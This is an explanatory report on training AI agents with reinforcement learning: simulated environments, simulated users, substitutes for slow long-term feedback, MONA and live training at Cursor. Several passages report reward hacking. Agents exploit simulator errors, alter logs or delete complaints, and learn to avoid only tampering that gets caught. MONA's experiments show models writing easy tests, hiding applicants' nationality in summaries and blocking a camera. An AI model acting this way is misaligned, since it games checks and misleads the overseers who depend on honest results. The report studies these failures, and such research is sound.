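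- **Written reasoning.** An agent trained in ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning scored 1.0% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% for an agent that did write it out. Reasoning didn't always help in the trained environment. In one comparison, the agent without it did better there, at 77% against 73%, probably because it had learned shortcuts that worked only in that environment.
- **Earlier exposure.** Fine-tuning on recordings from an environment protected the model's skill there, even when many of the recordings were the model's own unfiltered attempts. With fine-tuning, Sokoban training cost the model about 4 points in WebShop instead of 19. But Sokoban was missing from the recordings, and the model's Sokoban score became more fragile.

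The protection from earlier exposure is really a form of coverage, since the developer has to know in advance which environments to include.

These results are compatible with Corecraft's. GLM 4.6 is about 45 times larger than the Llama model, and the tests outside its training environment all involved calling software tools, as its training did. Moving from a box puzzle to a shopping site is a bigger change. A developer who trains in many environments at once would also expect less forgetting than Liu, Guan and colleagues saw after training in one. Their results do show that an agent's training score can rise while its performance on other tasks stays the same or gets worse.

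### Generating environments automatically

If transfer is limited, developers need more environments than people can write by hand. Li and colleagues divide methods for generating environments automatically into those that produce rules or code and those that use a neural network as the environment.

Du, Gong and colleagues, in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, start from a programming problem and turn the operations in its solution into tools. The agent has to solve the problem by calling those tools one after another instead of writing the program. This can turn a large stock of existing problems into practice at using tools, and a program can check the answers.

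Li and colleagues write that there are established ways to check whether generated environments are correct, but much less research on how to measure their diversity, complexity and realism. A developer can therefore generate thousands of environments that all work properly without knowing whether they're varied enough to teach an agent anything general.

When a neural network plays the environment, developers call it a *world model*: it predicts how the environment would respond, so they can use it in the environment's place. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, built two of these for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The replacement works as follows:

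1. A developer writes a prompt that describes the tools, the starting state and any special conditions. In one example, the environment is a Linux computer with only 2 GB of free disk space.
2. The agent writes a command, such as one to install a large software package.
3. The world model reads the prompt, the history and the command, then writes what a real terminal would have displayed. In this case, the download finishes but the installation fails because the disk is full. No computer has run the command.
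4. The agent reads the error and writes another command. The world model has to remember what has happened so far, so if the agent asks how much disk space is left, the answer should fit the earlier failure.
5. When the episode ends, a grader scores the agent's work, and RL updates the agent's weights in the usual way.

In symbols, the world model $f_\theta$ predicts the next observation as

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

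where $c$ is the prompt, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has observed so far, and $a_{\le t}$ is everything it has done, including its latest action.

The Qwen Team trained its world models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, including terminals, websites and phone apps. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' predictions with what the real environments had returned. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The Qwen model scored only 37.8 at simulating a search engine, because the web is too large and changes too often for a model to reproduce accurately.

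An imperfect simulator can still be useful. The Qwen Team used a small set of real sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday computer work, to generate 4,000 simulated environments. It had not trained its simulator, a world model, on any OpenClaw data. A smaller Qwen model that trained in these environments improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of everyday computer work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

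### Simulated search and deliberate disturbances

The Qwen Team also compared simulated training with training on a live search engine. It generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphone sales in 2029. The world model produced search results and web pages that agreed with the database. Because the facts were invented, the agent couldn't answer from memory and was less likely to mistake them for real facts later.

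The test was WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents fill in tables with information from the real web. Its main score, F1, rewards an agent both for finding the required entries and for getting them right. The model scored 34.0% before training. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent with simulated search reached 50.3%, and the one with live search reached 45.6%.

Training with a simulated search engine suited this test, but it isn't necessarily better than training with a real one in general. The Qwen Team had instructed its world model to keep full answers out of the short summaries in the search results, so the agent had to open the pages to find them. Over training, the agent went from opening pages about 2.5 times per task to about 4. With live search, the number fell to about 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information. Opening pages helps when an agent has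 a large table to fill in, as it did in this test.

A fairer comparison would have cut down the live summaries in the same way. The advantage may come from leaving out information, which the simulation merely makes easy to do. The result also comes from one model and one benchmark, tested by the team that built the simulator.

The Qwen Team tried other disturbances in simulated office and programming tools. It told the world model to return occasional errors, split long results over several pages, or complete only part of a batch of operations. Corecraft's unmarked search limit is a similar difficulty. The table gives success rates in percent for the same model on Tool-Decathlon and on MCPMark, another benchmark of software tool use.

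| Training | Tool-Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulation without special instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulation with special instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Simulated training improved the agent very little without the instructions, so the instructions seem to account for most of the gain. Besides specifying disturbances, they told the world model how to format its responses and what the final state had to be for the agent to succeed. The Qwen Team attributes the weak result without them to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. Some of the gain on Tool-Decathlon and MCPMark therefore probably comes from a more accurate simulation, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the disturbances.

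### States that nobody planned for

An agent in training tries things that the simulator's designer did not expect. For example, an accounting simulator might have code for creating, approving and paying an invoice, but not for reversing a payment. If the agent tries to reverse one during training, the simulator returns an error, and the agent may learn that reversing payments isn't worth trying.

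A world model can respond to any request, but its response may be wrong. For example, it might report that a transaction was reversed but leave the account balance unchanged. The agent could then learn that it can fix any mistake by asking for a reversal.

Small errors also build up. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured environments such as ALFWorld and SciWorld. If errors were independent, the probability of a 50-step episode containing no errors would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because one error often causes others. Web pages are harder to predict in full, so developers often train a model to predict only what changes after a click.

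An agent can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, which is another form of reward hacking. The Qwen Team raises this concern about its own results, but notes that the agents also improved on benchmarks that ran in real software. That is good evidence that the agents learned something useful, though they may have learned some exploits too.

The Qwen Team concludes that a detailed starting state is essential, because without one the simulation is less accurate and the agent gains less. Simulation is therefore least reliable where developers might want it most, in companies whose software and data they can't see.

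### Simulated customers

The language models that play customers in training often imitate people poorly. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier findings that these models are predictable and cooperative, and write in well-organised sentences. A real customer might leave out the order number, get annoyed and then ask about something else.

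*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with the real ones. The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while the real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. The benchmark's automatic score had essentially no relation to how people judged the service quality. A developer could therefore train an agent to score higher without making customers any happier.

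Simulated users aren't always easier than real ones, though. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) reports a study of the benchmark's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on hard ones. An agent's success rate also changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. That is more than the 7.4 points GLM 4.6 gained on τ²-Bench, the benchmark's successor, where a model also plays the customer.

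Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were least accurate when standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent trained only with simulated users may therefore be least prepared to serve these speakers.

One possible solution is to train a model specifically to behave like a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous et al., 2025) did this by reversing the roles in existing conversations, so that the model learned to write the person's messages instead of the assistant's. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, there were 384,000 conversations. Real conversations include the vague and badly worded requests that an ordinary model, trained to be helpful and clear, rarely writes. But like other records of real work, they can't show how the person would have reacted to a different answer.

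### Which properties of an environment help

Some of the cleanest evidence concerns the simulator's accuracy. In the OpenClaw experiment, the Qwen Team also trained the same agent with a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator. The agent gained 1.3 points on one benchmark and lost 0.1 on the other, compared with gains of 4.3 and 7.1 points with the specialised world model. The experiment covered only one agent, and the Qwen Team created one of the two benchmarks, but the comparison isolates the choice of simulator fairly well.

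There is also reasonable evidence for giving the agent more information to sort through. Liu, Guan and colleagues first noticed that training on ALFWorld, which had the shortest state descriptions, preserved other skills least well. When they added irrelevant text, most of the other scores improved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the environment themselves, but it comes from a single small model in simple text environments.

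The case for training on tasks that need long plans is weaker. Training on SciWorld and Sokoban preserved other skills best, and their episodes were the longest on average, at 43.5 and 44.0 steps. But training on ALFWorld preserved them least, and its episodes averaged 42.0 steps, so the argument rests on small differences among four environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues call their evidence at this stage "indicative rather than conclusive".

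The two studies of training environments seem to disagree about realism. Mehta and colleagues think it contributed to Corecraft's results, but they didn't compare Corecraft with a less realistic version. Liu, Guan and colleagues argue that realism isn't a main factor, because an agent trained on the abstract Sokoban puzzle did better in SciWorld (13.0%) than one trained on ALFWorld's household chores (10.0%).

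That comparison is less convincing after longer training. The Sokoban agent had improved less in its own environment than the ALFWorld agent had in its own, so it had less opportunity to forget. When Liu, Guan and colleagues trained it for twice as long, it improved more in Sokoban than the other agent had in ALFWorld, and its SciWorld score dropped to 9.7%. Training in Sokoban no longer had an advantage over training in ALFWorld, but ALFWorld's closer resemblance to SciWorld didn't provide a meaningful advantage either.

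Both groups could be partly right, because a realistic company also contains a lot of irrelevant information and many multi-step tasks. Corecraft may have worked because of those features, and a developer could then get much of the benefit from a cheaper, less realistic environment. Nobody has yet tested this by changing an environment's realism while keeping its complexity the same.

The effect of variety, which is the main reason to generate thousands of environments, is also hard to judge from these experiments. None of them changed the number of different environments while holding the total amount of training constant. They also didn't test whether an agent's skills carry over to projects lasting months, or whether safety training carries over along with the skills. Nearly all the evidence for transfer comes from benchmarks, where someone has already written down the task and decided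 what counts as success.

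## Why is feedback on long-term results scarce, and what can stand in for it?

In reinforcement learning, each update of the weights has to wait for scores, and training takes many updates, one after another. The mathematics allows a score that arrives after a year, such as the number of wrong invoices that an accounting firm traces to its agent's code, but waiting that long for each update would make training take many years.

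### What waiting does to training

Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks and runs an agent on each one 64 times, for a total of 640,000 episodes. If each episode takes an hour, 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel will finish in 64 hours. If each takes a year, the developer will wait a year for the first update even with all 640,000 running at once. A hundred successive updates would take a century if each used results from the model that the previous update produced.

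The developer could start some episodes every day. After the first year, results would arrive daily, but they would describe the behaviour of a model from a year earlier. DeepSeek-AI took about nine months to go from DeepSeek-V3.2 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so many of these results would concern a model that the company had already replaced.

Sometimes an agent works for only an hour, but the result takes a year to appear. The short run uses less computing time, but GRPO still needs to compare the results of many attempts at the same task. If an agent makes 64 attempts at updating a firm's tax software, the firm can release only one version to all its customers. It can't find out how the other 63 would have turned out with the same customers and the same change in tax law.

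A late result also gives little information about any one action. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit, whether it follows ten minutes of work or a year of it. An agent that takes 200 actions on each of 250 working days takes 50,000 actions, and that one bit would be the only feedback on all of them. During the year, staff leave and competitors cut their prices, so the score depends partly on events the agent didn't influence. Averaging over more episodes would reduce this noise, but the developer has few year-long episodes.

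### When a simulated clock helps

A simulator can simulate a year in seconds if it can calculate what happens. This works perfectly for chess and loan interest, because the rules determine the consequences.

Simulation works less well when its designers have to guess the rules. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for months, ordering stock and setting prices. A language model estimates how strongly each product's sales depend on its price, and a formula turns the estimate into daily sales. *Vending-Bench* is a test, but an agent trained in such a simulator would learn to set prices for the simulated customers, even if real customers behave differently.

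A simulator could catch the duplicated tax logic from the earlier example. On simulated day 300 it could change the tax rules, have a simulated programmer update one copy, and check the invoices. But somebody would have to think of this sequence and guess how often programmers miss the second copy. If the guess is too low, the agent learns that copying is safe.

### Two estimates from 2021

In the 2021 exchange between Ngo and Christiano, one commenter gave a rough estimate of how scarce long-term feedback is. The commenter suggested that deployment evaluation can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more per case than training feedback, because developers evaluate a system once but need enough training scores for gradient descent. At that ratio, the money for 640,000 training scores would buy 64 to 640 evaluations.

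Ngo thought the difference would be large. He imagined whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people, studying the effects of the most powerful systems for years. He also pointed out that deployment evaluation can cover long periods, and wasn't sure how to convert time into cost. The arithmetic above suggests that there is no general way to do so, since more money buys more parallel copies but doesn't shorten the year.

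Christiano expected a much smaller gap. He thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and saw a close to 50% chance that long-term consequences would be too expensive to train on. He also argued that the step from a month to two years is short on a logarithmic scale. A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month. If training can handle the range from a second to a month, extending it to two years might not be much harder.

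Earlier in the exchange, Ngo had argued that a longer version of a task is usually a different task. Increasing someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, he wrote, but over a year it might mean doing original research. Christiano agreed that such tasks differ, but thought useful work would push developers towards longer horizons anyway.

The figure of 10,000 plans seems plausible. A thousand companies with ten plans each would be enough. The harder question is what a model could learn from them, because, as with the customer-service records discussed earlier, each plan comes with the results of one course of action. People also choose their actions for reasons, and those reasons may affect the result. Here is an invented set of 10,000 software projects, some of which rewrote their old code:

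| State of the project | Rewrote the code | Share that failed | Left the code alone | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 1,600 | 45% | 1,000 | 60% |
| Healthy | 400 | 10% | 7,000 | 15% |
| All projects | 2,000 | 38% | 8,000 | 21% |

Projects that rewrote their code failed nearly twice as often overall as those that didn't, but they failed less often within each group. Rewriting looks harmful in the bottom row only because managers mostly tried it on projects already in trouble. A developer can correct for this if the records include the state of each project. If the manager sensed the trouble but never wrote it down, the developer can't make the correction, and a model trained on the totals would learn to avoid rewrites.

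When an agent plans differently from the people in the records, the number of matching records also falls quickly with each decision. Suppose a plan has 50 decisions and the agent would make the recorded choice 80% of the time at each one. The probability of matching all 50 is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, so the expected number of complete matches in 10,000 plans is about 0.14. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but they need assumptions about how to combine them.

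Historical plans are therefore more useful for training a model to predict results than for scoring a new plan directly. Similarly, Christiano thought that developers might only need to train predictors of deployment evaluation, and that predicting a result is often much easier than producing the sophisticated behaviour that leads to it.

### Learning from later estimates

A developer who can't wait for the end of a project can compare two estimates made along the way. This is *temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton set out in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). The model keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how well things will turn out from each situation $s$. When it moves from one situation to the next, it updates the earlier estimate:

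$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is any reward received on the way, $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the difference between the model's earlier prediction and its current one.

Suppose an agent manages a project for a client, who will decide in December whether to renew the contract. At the end of March, the model puts the chance of renewal at 60%. The agent misses a deadline in April, and the estimate drops to 50%. No reward has arrived yet, so $r = 0$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new estimate for situations like the one in March is 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.60), or 0.59. The agent's actions in April can also get a score of −0.10 eight months before the client decides.

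This works well when there are many actual outcomes to learn from. Gerald Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes a backgammon program that learned this way, one version of which played 1.5 million games against itself. Each win or loss corrected the program's estimates for the last positions, which in turn corrected its estimates for earlier ones. Some jobs also have good estimates from the start. Christiano's example was day trading, where the current market price of a trader's holdings is a strong guide to their value, but a half-finished software project has no such price.

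The method fails when the earlier and later estimates leave out the same thing. If the model's estimates don't account for the danger of duplicated tax logic, they will be about the same in March, April and May, and the differences between them will be close to zero. The error appears only when the invoices go wrong. Even then, the correction reaches earlier estimates slowly. Suppose the estimate was 90% in every month and the real result was a failure. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for the last month falls to 81%. On the next pass through the record, the estimate for the month before falls only to 89.1%. Developers can replay records many times or use versions of the method that pass corrections back faster, but somebody still has to wait for a real result.

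### Predicting results from early signs

Economists and medical researchers have a similar problem, since they often need to judge a job-training programme or a drug before they know its final effects. They use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the later result.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several surrogates into one prediction in *The Surrogate Index*. Their main example is a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work, and the final result is employment over nine years. The procedure has three steps:

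1. In data from people whose long-term results are known, fit a model that predicts the long-term result $Y$ from early signs $S$, such as employment in each of the first six quarters, and background characteristics $X$. The prediction is $h(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$.
2. In the experiment, wait only long enough to measure the early signs, then calculate $h(S, X)$ for everyone.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the group that got the programme. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

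Athey and colleagues found that, after only a year and a half, the index would have let them estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were also 35% smaller, because the index leaves out some of the random variation in later employment.

The estimate depends on the strong assumption that, once you know a person's early signs and background characteristics, knowing whether they were in the programme doesn't help you predict their long-term result. The programme therefore has to work entirely through the early signs. If it also gave people a qualification that only improved their employment in the fifth year, the index would miss that benefit. The link between early and late employment must also be the same in the experiment as in the earlier data. Athey and colleagues give ways to check the first assumption and to limit the possible error, but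 some of these also require later results.

Google had a version of this problem with search advertising. Showing more adverts raises revenue at once, but users who see poor ones may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured this learning by showing one group of users a different set of adverts for an extended period while a control group saw the usual ones. Both groups then saw the same adverts, so any difference in how often they clicked must have come from what they had learned earlier.

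Hohnhold and colleagues then built a model that predicts this long-term change from measurements available in a short experiment. The main influences were the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they led to. Suppose extra adverts raise revenue per search by 5%, but users gradually become 6% less likely to click. Revenue ends up at 1.05 × 0.94, or about 98.7% of its original level. A grader that measured only the first week would have rewarded the change. Google used the findings to halve the number of adverts in its mobile search results.

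Google derived its fast measure from slow experiments it had already run, and it had a stable product and an enormous number of users. Good surrogates are harder to find for agents' work on software. In the study of three successive code changes described earlier, broken tests predicted later problems, but none of the structural properties examined did so when the old tests still passed. A developer who had chosen tidy structure as the surrogate would therefore have trained agents on a measure that did not predict those problems.

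In a much worse example from medicine, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these heartbeats go with a higher risk of death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of two of these drugs in patients who had already had fewer irregular beats when taking them. The drugs improved this early sign but caused deaths in another way. Of the 755 patients who then took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

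This kind of failure is more likely in RL because of reward hacking. Athey and colleagues' programme wasn't designed to raise their index, whereas RL would reinforce any attempt that improved the early signs, even if the result got no better. GRPO also needs a separate score for every attempt, whereas the index estimates a programme's average effect across many people. A prediction that's good on average can be very noisy for a single case.

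### Training forecasters on questions with known answers

Developers can avoid waiting for results by asking the model about past events. They choose a question whose answer is now known, such as whether a company met a deadline, and give the model only information from before the answer was known. The model gives a probability, and a program scores it immediately, often with the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

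In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on about 110,000 questions, most of them generated automatically. When they averaged seven of its predictions per question, its Brier score was 0.193, about as good as that of OpenAI's o1, a much stronger general model. The trained model's probabilities were also better calibrated than o1's, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened.

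*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on open-ended questions drawn from news reports. The model matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on resolved events improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's Brier score by 27%, enough to beat a Qwen model about seven times its size.

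So outcome-based training clearly improves forecasts. It's less clear how much it helps with one-year results, partly because test questions need to resolve after the model's pretraining text ends. If that text runs to January 2026, it may contain the answer to any question resolved before then. A one-year question that starts in January 2026 is safe, but nobody can score it until January 2027. Developers can avoid the wait by using an older model or removing recent text from pretraining, but the resulting forecaster has less information about the present. Short questions are much easier to supply, but a short test period, such as Chandak and colleagues' four months, gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

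*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses several subtle ways that answers can leak. A search restricted to old pages may return a page that someone has since edited. A set of resolved questions can also give away answers. If it includes a question about whether something will happen by 2040, the event has probably happened already, because otherwise the question would still be open.

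Christiano thought a model trained on one-day predictions would at first do badly at predicting 10 or 100 days ahead, but could improve a lot with a moderate amount of further training. If that also holds for predictions a year ahead, developers might need only a few thousand one-year cases. The three forecasting studies didn't test this.

To train an agent with a forecaster, a developer would use the forecaster's predicted result for each of the 64 attempts as that attempt's score. But the forecaster learned from events as they happened, so its predictions about actions that people rarely took have the same weakness as the software table above. The agent can also find attempts that the forecaster overrates.

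Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the second effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large scoring model in place of the true judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. When they optimised a language model against those predictions, the predicted score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. Larger predictors and more data postponed the fall. If real results took a year to arrive, a developer who optimised too far would see only the predicted score rising until the first results came in.

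### Judging the step instead of the result

The other substitutes try to estimate a result from data. A developer can also ask a person or a model to judge each step by its likely results as the agent takes it. This is called *process-based feedback*, as distinct from *outcome-based feedback*, which scores the agent on what happened.

Feedback on steps and feedback on final results are easy to compare in mathematics because a judge can check whether a step is valid without knowing what comes next. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as process-based feedback, with less labelling. Getting correct reasoning as well required either process-based feedback or a model trained to imitate it. Steps in a year-long project are harder to judge. No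 rule makes copying a function valid or invalid, so the judge has to estimate its *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

Christiano used software to illustrate the tradeoff between process-based and outcome-based feedback. With process-based feedback, people read the agent's code, ask the agent to explain its decisions, and judge the work without running it. With outcome-based feedback, they run the code, monitor the resources it uses, and see what users report in the first hour. He thought running the code would often work better, particularly when the programmer is more skilled than the judge.

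Outcome-based feedback also rewards code that only makes the measurements look good. An agent could score well by altering logs or deleting user complaints. If the company discovers the tampering months later, it can add the incident to the training data as an example of what not to do. The agent might then learn not to tamper, or just to avoid tampering that people later catch (discussed in a later section). Christiano's "wild" guess was that tampering had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

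A sceptic replied that businesses would have good reason to prevent this, because using such an agent would hurt them much as dishonest accounting does. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably affect profits, but he didn't think this would force companies to solve the underlying problem, because they could often train away any failure common enough to be noticed.

The strictest version of process-based feedback is *myopic training*, which scores each action only by a judgement of that action and ignores later rewards. Ngo argued in 2020 that this would take a lot of work. Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good idea. In ordinary RL, the developer can give it a score of zero and wait for the reply. If the reply is good, the training algorithm passes some of the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the judge has to work out the email's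 value before anyone replies. Ngo thought that for an unfamiliar strategy, the judge would have to predict the outcome and then evaluate it, which would be harder than observing the actual outcome.

Ngo also objected to a compromise in which the judge waits until the end before approving each step. If a series of actions has misled the judge into thinking the final state is excellent, the judge will approve all of those actions, and training will reinforce them just as ordinary RL would.

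Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended myopic training. He argued that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, since no one can wait 100 years to score it, and that developers can't yet trust the agent to make that prediction. He also thought people are better at approving actions than at designing rewards. In a boat-racing game, an agent that got points for hitting targets learned to drive in circles instead of finishing the race, which a person watching would not have approved. To handle unfamiliar strategies, Shah proposed making the judge stronger than the agent, for example by giving it help from other models. He agreed that myopic training probably had little advantage if the agent was stronger than the judge.

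Shah was later one of the authors of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which tested the idea at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary RL, the return for an action at step $t$ includes all the later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval $A$ of the action:

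$$G_t^{\text{MONA}} = r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

The overseer can look as far ahead as it wants when judging an action, but the agent's reward does not depend on what the action later causes. The agent can therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer approves of the steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so the measured reward went up while the programs got worse. With MONA, the test-writing step got no credit when the program later passed, and the model didn't learn to write easy tests.

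In another setting, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. The rewards contained a bias related to the applicants' nationality, and ordinary RL led the model to hide the nationality in its summaries so that it could use it when deciding. MONA prevented this as well. In the last setting, a simple grid, an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary RL, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could keep collecting reward for others, but it behaved as intended with MONA.

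These results support Shah's claim that myopic training can prevent plans in which one step sets up a later cheat. They do little to answer Ngo's point about cost, because the tasks were short and the overseers could recognise a good step. MONA also can't stop an agent from fooling the overseer in a single step. Because it gives the agent no credit for later results, it removes useful surprises along with harmful ones. If an odd-looking design turned out to save a company months of work, the agent would learn nothing from that success unless someone used it to improve the overseer's judgement.

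### What each substitute can reveal about a one-year result

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | The duplicated tax logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | Whether the expected result got better or worse after each stage | A danger missing from both the earlier and the later estimate | Missed until enough real projects have gone wrong |
| Surrogate index | The average long-term effect of a kind of change, if it works through the early signs | Effects that bypass those signs, or the result of one particular attempt | Caught if duplication is among the signs and past data link it to errors |
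| Forecaster trained on resolved questions | The probability of a result in cases similar to past ones | Reliable results for actions that people seldom took | Possibly flagged as a risk, if similar failures were recorded |
| Expected-value judgement, including MONA | Consequences that the overseer can foresee | Consequences that nobody foresees | Caught if the reviewer notices the copy and knows why it matters |

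A reviewer is the most likely to catch the copied tax logic before it causes problems, because experienced programmers know the danger from projects that went wrong years ago. They would have no such experience with a new kind of mistake that only agents make.

Some real one-year results would then be necessary, but far fewer than 640,000. If a habit leads to serious errors in 5% of projects, following 400 comparable projects for a year would measure that rate to within about two percentage points. That's too few projects to train an agent on directly, but enough to show that an estimate of 1% from a surrogate or forecaster was too low.

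## Can feedback from real users fill the gap?

A company whose agent already has customers sees real work every day. That work includes vague requests and colleagues who edit the same file as the agent, so the company doesn't have to simulate them. Users also often react within minutes. Training on this feedback can close much of the gap in coverage. It helps much less with tasks whose results take a year to appear, because the score usually comes from the user's first reaction.

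### Why developers want to train on real use

Agents pick up the quirks of whatever environment they train in. In *Learning on the job*, a talk about training agents for businesses, Feng (2026) described a run in which network faults made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses grew shorter, although the grader did not penalise length. An attempt with ten calls had about a 65% chance of hitting at least one fault, so short attempts were safer. That habit is useless to a customer whose network works. An agent that trains in the customer's own software may still pick up quirks, but they will be quirks of the environment in which it is used.

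In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the user is the hardest part to simulate when training Composer, the coding agent in the code editor Cursor. They find a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer, and simulated users introduce their own errors, as the experiments with simulated customers showed. Even the simulated computer can be flawed, and the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake.

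### From a keystroke to a new model

The first model Cursor trained on live use was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab makes single suggestions and doesn't carry out whole tasks. The editor shows a suggestion, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

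$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth +0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model does better to stay silent. (Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to others.)

Cursor then updates the model with a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

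Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model did, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that action. The update makes rewarded suggestions more probable and penalised ones less probable. Unlike GRPO, it needs only one action per situation, which matters a lot here because no programmer will review 64 versions of the same edit. But the signal is noisy, since a high reward may only mean that the edit was easy to guess. Jackson and colleagues write that live training needs large batches of data before it makes visible progress.

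The formula also holds only for suggestions from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch what people do with it. In 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Developers can reuse older data if they recorded how probable each action was, a practice that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes in production systems. If the old model made a suggestion 10% of the time and the new one would make it 20% of the time, its reward counts double. But if the old model made that suggestion only one time in a million, the reward from a single example is multiplied by 200,000, and the data has no rewards for suggestions the old model never made.

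The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. People therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Even this simple signal requires guessing what the user meant. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

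Composer's cycle is longer because there is more to interpret. By March 2026, Cursor could release an updated version as often as every five hours. The editor records how people respond to the agent. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into scores, which it uses to calculate new weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own, CursorBench, and releases it if no results are significantly worse.

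Cursor checked the results for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margin of error or how long an edit had to stay to count. Still, the test measured changes in real work, which most of the transfer experiments could not do.

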